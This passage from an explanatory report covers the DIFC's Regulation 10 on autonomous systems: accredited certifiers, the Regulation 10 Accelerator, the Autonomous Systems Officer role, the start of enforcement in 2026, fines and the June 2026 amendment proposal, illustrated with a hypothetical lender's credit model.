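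Both descriptions come from the certifiers' business partners. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, ran the webinar with White Label, and Vanta was promoting its work with Middle East Privacy. The descriptions are probably right about the accreditations, since the DIFC could easily contradict a false claim, but they don't give dates or conditions. There appears to be no official public list of approved bodies. Before signing a contract, a firm should ask the Commissioner's office to confirm the certifier's status in writing.

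The word "external" may mean that somebody inside the DIFC could also issue certificates, or only that White Label is a separate company. If the Commissioner's office could certify Systems itself, it might later have to investigate products it had assessed.

The certifiers' independence is a practical concern because both also sell help with compliance. White Label is a privacy consultancy, and Middle East Privacy supplies outsourced ASOs. An ASO helps assess a System's risks and manage its compliance, so a company that supplied the ASO and then certified the System would be judging its own work. Malik doesn't suggest that Middle East Privacy does both for any client, and the company could avoid the conflict by not selling both services to the same customer.

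In November 2025, if White Label had already advised a bank on its AI system and had to refuse the certification work to stay independent, the bank would have had no other outside certifier. The lender in the example should therefore choose its certifier before it hires advisers.

### The Regulation 10 Accelerator

The Commissioner's office also created the Regulation 10 Accelerator, which lets firms test a System without seeking a certificate. In June 2024, Baker said in the DIFC's award application that the planned accelerator would review the privacy protections built into a System and be "compatible with any sandbox environment". Waystone's guide, probably from 2025, reports that the DIFC had recently "soft-launched" it.

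Waystone describes the Accelerator as a sandbox in which firms can check a System against Regulation 10 and the principles of privacy by design (building data protection into a product from the start). It is open to firms developing, buying or already using an AI system. The testing covers legal, technological, privacy and policy questions. Firms applied by email, and Waystone expected the DIFC to explain the application process in later guidance.

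GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10 Accelerator Framework*, another AI-generated entry, describes more detailed entry rules. According to this summary, companies outside the DIFC can also apply. An applicant answers some initial questions, then provides a design document and demonstrates the System. Either side can apparently ask for a binding mutual confidentiality agreement. A firm should confirm these terms with the Commissioner's office before preparing an application.

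A design document and a demonstration could reveal that the credit model has no way to call in a loan officer, or that it collects data it doesn't need. They are less likely to reveal that the model refuses too many applicants from one neighbourhood, which may only become clear after thousands of real decisions. A polished demonstration may also leave out the errors that staff make when they use the System in a hurry.

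A good result in the Accelerator is useful evidence that a firm took its design duties seriously, but it isn't a certificate. Regulation 10.3.3 makes no exception for Systems that have passed another test.

Taking part could even be risky for a firm that already uses a high-risk System, because its application would show the regulator a use that Regulation 10.3.3 prohibits. Waystone mentions no immunity for participants, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't make the use lawful. Such a firm should ask before applying whether the Commissioner's enforcement staff can see what it submits. A lender that isn't yet using its model faces much less risk, especially if it demonstrates the model with invented applicants.

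### The survey on the ASO

Regulation 10 describes the ASO mostly by comparison with a DPO. This leaves unclear how much the ASO has to know about machine learning and whether the ASO can stop a System that appears to be causing harm.

According to Waystone, the DIFC launched a survey that invited individuals to comment on what they expected of the ASO. No results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the answers changed anything. In 2026, the DIFC proposed that ASOs should have more technical and regulatory expertise than DPOs.

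Waystone advised firms to plan for an appointment in the meantime and to consider whether an existing employee could do the job. The Riffle reported more definitely that one person could be both DPO and ASO if they had the right skills, which is a reasonable reading of the rule. Still, a DPO who understands privacy law but can't question a vendor's bias tests would be a poor choice for the lender. A manager whose bonus depends on how many loans the model approves would also be a poor choice, because the role calls for independence.

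A firm without a suitable employee can hire an outside Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO). Malik describes the job as assessing risks, monitoring the processing, advising senior management and supporting compliance. An outsourced ASO could do all of this, provided the contract gives them access to the System and to the people who decide how to use it.

The Riffle and Malik both state that Deployers and Operators must each appoint an ASO. The regulation requires "the Deployer or Operator" to make the appointment, which suggests that one ASO is enough. If the vendor runs the credit model on the lender's behalf, the literal text would let both companies rely on the vendor's ASO. That is a weak arrangement for the lender, since the vendor's ASO may know the software well but not how loan officers use the scores. The lender should appoint its own ASO unless the Commissioner's office confirms that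 it doesn't have to.

### Webinars and workshops

The Commissioner's office was holding data protection talks before Regulation 10 came into force. The Global Privacy Assembly's *A12. Dubai International Financial Centre Website anb Outreach* (2023) describes a monthly series called "Tuesdays with Lori", in which Baker represented the office. The DIFC put the presentations on its website, which it designed particularly to help small and medium-sized companies.

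The Riffle reports that the office offered Regulation 10 training and workshops on privacy by design, the certification process and rule changes. It gives no dates, and the DIFC's main data protection page listed only general webinars. A company that missed a workshop could easily have found more public material from law firms than from the regulator.

| Event | Organiser | Connection with Regulation 10 |
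|---|---|---|
| "Tuesdays with Lori", monthly in 2023 | Commissioner's office | General talks that began before the rule |
| Training and workshops, undated | Commissioner's office | Privacy by design, certification and regulatory updates |
| Two-part webinar series, including 26 November 2025 | Pinsent Masons and White Label Consultancy | Compliance, certification and continuing duties |

The speakers at the half-hour session on 26 November were Martin Haywood, a partner at Pinsent Masons, and Federico Marengo, an associate partner at White Label. They planned to cover where to focus first, how to manage the certification process and which duties continue afterwards. Pinsent Masons' *Events and Training* page offers a recording from the series to people who register.

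The session is more useful than an ordinary law-firm briefing because an accredited certifier knows what it will ask applicants for. But it was a private event held by two firms with services to sell, and Marengo's advice would not bind the Commissioner if a lender followed it.

### The wait for certification and the notice of enforcement

The framework met the first of the four conditions for high-risk use, but firms could not get a certificate until there were bodies to issue one. Well after the framework was published, Waystone was still telling firms in its guide to prepare for the time "once accreditation bodies are established".

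| Period | State of the scheme | What a firm with a high-risk System could do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to August 2024 | No certification requirements | Keep the System out of commercial high-risk use |
| From September 2024, probably into 2025 | Requirements, but apparently no approved certifier | Prepare its evidence, but still not use the System |
| By 26 November 2025 | At least one outside certifier | Apply, and wait for the certificate |

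The rule was especially awkward for the lender in the second of these periods. A refused applicant could ask for evidence that the credit model met the Commissioner's requirements, but the lender could not have obtained the certificate to prove it. If the lender had obeyed the ban, however, it would not have refused anyone automatically. It could have kept its human underwriters and tested the model on invented applicants, since Regulation 10 covers only personal data.

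According to Waystone, the DIFC announced that it planned to begin enforcing Regulation 10 early in 2026 and that firms should be working towards certification of "appropriate systems". Waystone doesn't quote the announcement or give its date. Pinsent Masons supports this account in its invitation, which refers to approaching "key Regulation 10 compliance deadlines" but doesn't give a date.

The announcement was a sensible way to treat firms that could not yet comply. It is best understood as a statement of how the Commissioner would use his discretion, and it didn't change the law, which had been in force all along. A lender that started using an uncertified high-risk model in 2025 was still breaking the rule, although it could argue that a fine for that period would be unfair.

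The announcement could not stop anyone else from acting before the enforcement date. A refused applicant could still complain to the Commissioner or, after the July 2025 amendments, go straight to court.

According to Waystone, the announcement covered all of Regulation 10, not just certification. That was more generous than necessary, since firms could have written their notices to users and kept a register from the first day without a certifier's help. The announcement also left open whether the Commissioner would later penalise breaches from before 2026.

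If White Label was the only outside certifier in late November 2025, firms that needed a certificate had only a few weeks before the new year to apply to it, correct any faults and pass. They may also have lacked the further guidance that Waystone expected on the requirements and the ASO's role.

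## Enforcement and the proposal to amend the rule, 2026

Regulation 10 became law on 1 September 2023, the date on the cover of the official text. The Commissioner's office then planned to start enforcing it in 2026, but the office itself does not appear to have published the exact date.

### What began in January 2026

According to Waystone's guide, the DIFC planned to begin enforcement "early in 2026". Later accounts are more definite. Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026), an article on a technology company's blog, gives a compliance deadline of 1 January 2026 and describes the time before it as a transition period. Malik writes that "full enforcement" began in January but doesn't give the day.

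The evidence for 1 January as the start date of enforcement is weak. Noqta cites the DIFC's June 2026 press release, but the version Mid-East.Info republished doesn't mention enforcement. Malik cites no source. Both were writing for companies that sell help with compliance and benefit from a firm deadline. Two law firms, Mayer Brown and Hadef & Partners, also wrote about the rule in 2026, and neither mentioned a start date.

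The most likely explanation is that the DIFC told firms to expect enforcement early in the year and commentators treated this as a deadline. Enforcement probably began around January, but the exact day is unconfirmed. The phrase "transition period" is misleading because the rule was already binding before 2026.

It was also unclear how complete the rules were. On 19 January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected guidance that year on certification, both for Systems in general and for high-risk ones, even though the Commissioner had published his certification framework 16 months earlier. Mayer Brown may have overlooked it. But the framework is aimed at high-risk Systems, and the notes to Regulation 10 also anticipate general requirements for all Systems, which the Commissioner doesn't appear to have issued. If he hadn't, a firm with an ordinary customer service chatbot had no certification requirement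 in January 2026, but the rules on notice, design and the register applied to it in full.

### Inspections and decisions

No decision, fine or inspection under Regulation 10 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commissioner may have taken action that isn't public, because he publishes mostly totals and publishes them late.

The office says in its FAQs that it starts at least 100 inspections a year by sending firms an automated questionnaire through the DIFC Client Portal. DIFC listed 331 inspections and 310 thematic assessments for 2024 on its *Supervision & Enforcement* page. The office reaches only a small part of the zone, which had 8,844 active firms by June 2026, including 1,677 in AI, fintech and innovation. A hundred inspections would cover about 1% of all active firms.

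The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates financial firms in the DIFC, surveyed the firms it authorises and found that 52% used AI in 2025, up from 33% in 2024, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, July 2026* (2026). The survey is separate from the Commissioner's work, and many of the uses it counted may not involve personal data.

The Commissioner's office uses a risk rating to choose which firms to inspect. The DIFC names four of the factors: a firm's activity, number of employees, previous fines and whether its notification to the Commissioner is up to date. AI is not one of the four, though it might count as part of a firm's activity. A small lender with a clean record could therefore run a risky credit model without being an obvious candidate for inspection.

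A questionnaire is a good way to find out whether a firm has a register of its Systems, an ASO or a certificate, but not to find a biased model or a firm that hasn't realised its software is a System. For those cases the Commissioner would have to use his wider powers, which under the DIFC law include access to a firm's premises and processing equipment. A firm that ignores the questionnaire or answers it incompletely risks a fine for that alone.

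Enforcement before 2026 consisted mainly of penalties for missed paperwork. In 2024 the office issued 200 preliminary notices and 64 decision notices for administrative fines, which the DIFC attributes to basic failures such as not renewing a notification or not replying to an investigation. As of November 2025, the page listed only four decisions on the substance of a complaint, two from 2022 and one each from 2024 and 2025. The 2022 decisions predate Regulation 10, and the page doesn't connect the later two to AI. Three investigations from 2024 were still pending.

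If this pattern continues, a firm's first contact with the Commissioner over Regulation 10 is likely to be a questionnaire or a customer's complaint.

### What a breach can cost

Noqta puts fines at roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per violation. Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* (2025), a law firm's account of the July 2025 amendments, gives the same range. But those amendments introduced one fine and raised two others, all for breaches of specific articles of DP Law 2020. None is for breaching Regulation 10, as the list from Hadef & Partners shows.

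| Failure | Maximum before July 2025 | Maximum since |
|---|---|---|
| Not submitting the DPO's annual assessment (Article 19) | No specific fine | $25,000 |
| Not assessing the impact before high-risk processing (Article 20) | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Not following the rules on sharing data with public authorities (Article 28) | $10,000 | $50,000 |

A firm that uses AI can easily incur these fines. If the lender described earlier launched its credit model without an impact assessment and then missed its DPO's annual assessment, it could owe up to $75,000, not counting any fine for breaching Regulation 10.

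There seems to be no fixed fine for breaching Regulation 10. The DIFC law lets the Commissioner fine firms for breaking the regulations as well as the law, and set limits or a schedule of fines for particular breaches. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, he can also impose a general fine under Article 62(3) on top of any administrative fine, and the amounts in the law's schedule do not limit it. DIFC's *Consultation Paper No. 1* (2025) points out that this power covers contraventions of "the Law", a term that includes regulations made under it. The Commissioner should therefore be able to impose a general fine for an uncertified high-risk System. It could be more than $50,000 or less than $25,000.

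The Commissioner must give the firm written notice of the alleged facts and the amount of the fine. Under the DIFC regulations, the firm can object, and the Commissioner can't collect the fine until he has resolved the objection. If he confirms the fine, the firm has 30 days to go to court.

After a complaint, the Commissioner can direct a controller to stop a particular activity, which may hurt the controller more than a fine. For example, a lender that had replaced most of its underwriters with a model would find it hard to keep lending if it had to switch the model off.

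Individuals can also claim compensation from firms in the DIFC Courts under the new Article 64A of DP Law 2020, both for financial loss and for other harm such as distress, according to Baker McKenzie. In its 2025 consultation paper, the DIFC justified the change by saying that the Commissioner's enforcement aims to correct a firm's conduct, not to compensate the victim, and that people often struggle to prove that misuse of their data cost them money. The DIFC also worried that firms had too little incentive to comply if their main fear was a complaint to the Commissioner.

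A breach of Regulation 10 should support such a claim, again because "the Law" includes the regulations. But the applicant must have suffered damage from the breach. Someone with no income, whom the lender would have refused anyway, would gain little from proving that the model lacked a certificate. An applicant would have a much stronger case if the model had no way to call in a human and refused her because of an error that a loan officer would have noticed.

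### The June 2026 proposal

On 18 June 2026 the DIFC opened a consultation on amending its data protection regulations, with comments due by 18 July. *Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026* deals mainly with Regulation 10 and proposes a new Regulation 11. In the press release, Visser said the rules should remain "practical, clear and able to respond" to how firms use the technology.

Hadef & Partners, who give the most detailed public account of the proposal, conclude that it refines the existing scheme without restructuring it. It leaves the division of responsibility between Deployers and Operators unchanged, so the wide definition of a Deployer would remain.

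#### Safety and physical devices

The draft adds safety to the five design concepts in Regulation 10.3.1. Designers would need safeguards for identifying how a System uses data, assessing the risk of harm (including physical harm), and reducing discriminatory or biased outcomes. The draft also inserts the word "physical" into the paragraph on security.

These changes address a gap in the 2023 text, which was mostly about information and decisions. A security robot that recognises visitors' faces could keep their data confidential and treat everyone equally but still knock someone over. The part about bias adds less because the principles of ethics and fairness already cover it.

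Safety would also affect ordinary software, because Regulation 10.3.2 prohibits the commercial use of a System whose design doesn't follow the concepts. The lender would need to consider how a wrong refusal could harm an applicant, as well as whether the model treats groups equally. Firms would also have to review existing Systems, unless the final text gives those Systems extra time.

A new note to Regulation 10.2.2(a) would require notices for Systems that take the form of a device to be available through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant. The current duty refers to users of an "application or website service", which leaves it unclear how a robot without a screen should comply. Under the draft, the security robot could explain its data use aloud when a visitor speaks to it.

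The note doesn't fully settle who must receive the notice. A visitor who talks to the robot is plainly a user, but someone its camera films from across the lobby may not be. Because the wording is in a note, it would presumably be guidance and not a binding rule.

#### Frameworks and missing standards

The proposal would replace "principles" with "policy frameworks" in Regulation 10.2.2(b). According to Hadef & Partners, this would let firms refer to a wider range of recognised governance instruments when they describe a System's design. The change supports Baker's "plug and play" approach. The NIST framework, for instance, fits the new wording better because it is more a process for managing risk than a list of principles.

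The change makes it less risky to name an unlisted framework, but doubt remains because "recognised" is the law firm's word and it is unclear who must recognise the framework.

Some Systems have no suitable code, and the 2023 text doesn't specify what the notice should contain in that case. Under the proposed Regulation 10.2.2(b)(vi), the firm would have to describe the measures it took to comply with Article 14(3) of DP Law 2020, on privacy by design and by default. If a start-up built an AI agent that negotiates debt repayments and no standard for such agents existed, the start-up could write that the agent can access only the debts in question and deletes each conversation after a settlement.

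In such cases the Commissioner and any relevant advisory body could also ask for an impact assessment, or convene a review and audit body to recommend technical and governance measures. This would let the Commissioner examine new technology before a standard exists, and would give outside experts a clearer role than the existing Advisory Committee has had in public.

Open practical questions include who would sit on a review body, who would pay for it and how quickly it would have to finish. Its recommendations would probably not be binding, but a firm that rejected them without good reason would be in a weak position if harm followed. Hadef & Partners' account does not suggest that a favourable review could replace the certificate that high-risk Systems need.

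#### Responsibility inside the firm

The draft would change Regulation 10.3.3 to require more of the ASO, who would need competencies and authority broadly comparable to a DPO's, plus regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in governing and certifying Systems. This partly settles how much an ASO must know, though the draft apparently requires no exam or minimum experience.

Gulf News (2026) reported that the amendments aim to "define the role" of the ASO. They seem to define an ASO's qualifications more clearly than the powers of the role, since it remains unclear whether an ASO could halt a System that was causing harm.

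The draft doesn't appear to stop a DPO from also serving as ASO. The Riffle accepted this under the 2023 text, and Malik still described it as possible in September 2026. Hadef & Partners advise firms not to assume that a DPO can automatically fill both roles, which is the safer approach. A bank will probably need a separate ASO if its DPO is a contracts lawyer, but may not if the DPO came from its technology department.

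A proposed change to Regulation 10.3.4 would require even firms that don't need an ASO to make someone responsible for oversight and compliance. This matters most to firms that fall outside the high-risk ban when it is read narrowly, such as the lender with the unchanged 2015 model. That lender could presumably give the job to an existing manager.

Hadef & Partners report no change to the reference to sub-clause (a). That reference is the source of the dispute over how far the ban reaches. The omission is disappointing because the press release promised greater clarity on certification. The DIFC could end the dispute by deleting the reference or stating that the limit is intentional.

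#### Regulation 11

The new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners think he may then be able to accept outside schemes as equivalent in appropriate cases, so a System with a robust certificate from elsewhere might not have to repeat the full certification process in the DIFC.

The proposal addresses the shortage of certifiers by letting the Commissioner recognise foreign schemes. If he did, a vendor selling the same credit model in several countries could avoid paying for repeated tests, and its customers would no longer depend on one or two local firms. But he wouldn't have to recognise any scheme, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a poor fit because it doesn't certify individual Systems.

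Regulation 11 would also give certification a stronger legal basis, since the Commissioner issued the current framework as guidance, but it could not entirely remove the conflict with Article 50 of DP Law 2020, which covers voluntary certification.

### No final text by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the DIFC does not appear to have enacted the amendments or published the responses or new guidance on Regulation 10. Waystone's update of 7 August covers other DIFC reforms, including new company rules that took effect that month, but lists no change to the data protection regulations. On 9 August, Noqta said the amendments were still moving toward enactment.

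The delay is not long enough to suggest that the DIFC has dropped the proposal. In 2025, the changes to DP Law 2020 were enacted about three and a half months after consultation ended. At that pace, the new amendments would have been enacted around 30 October 2026, so they were only about five weeks behind.

The final text may also differ from the draft. In 2025 the DIFC proposed extending the law to any firm that offered goods or services to people in the zone or monitored their behaviour there, but left this out of the law it enacted, according to DLA Piper. In its 2025 consultation paper, the DIFC warned readers not to act on its proposals before enactment.

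The 2023 text therefore still applies. A lender can prepare for the changes by training its ASO or adding safety tests to its vendor contract, since neither step conflicts with the current rule. It can't yet rely on Regulation 11. If the vendor offers a foreign certificate for a model that falls under the high-risk ban, the lender still needs one from a body the Commissioner has accredited.
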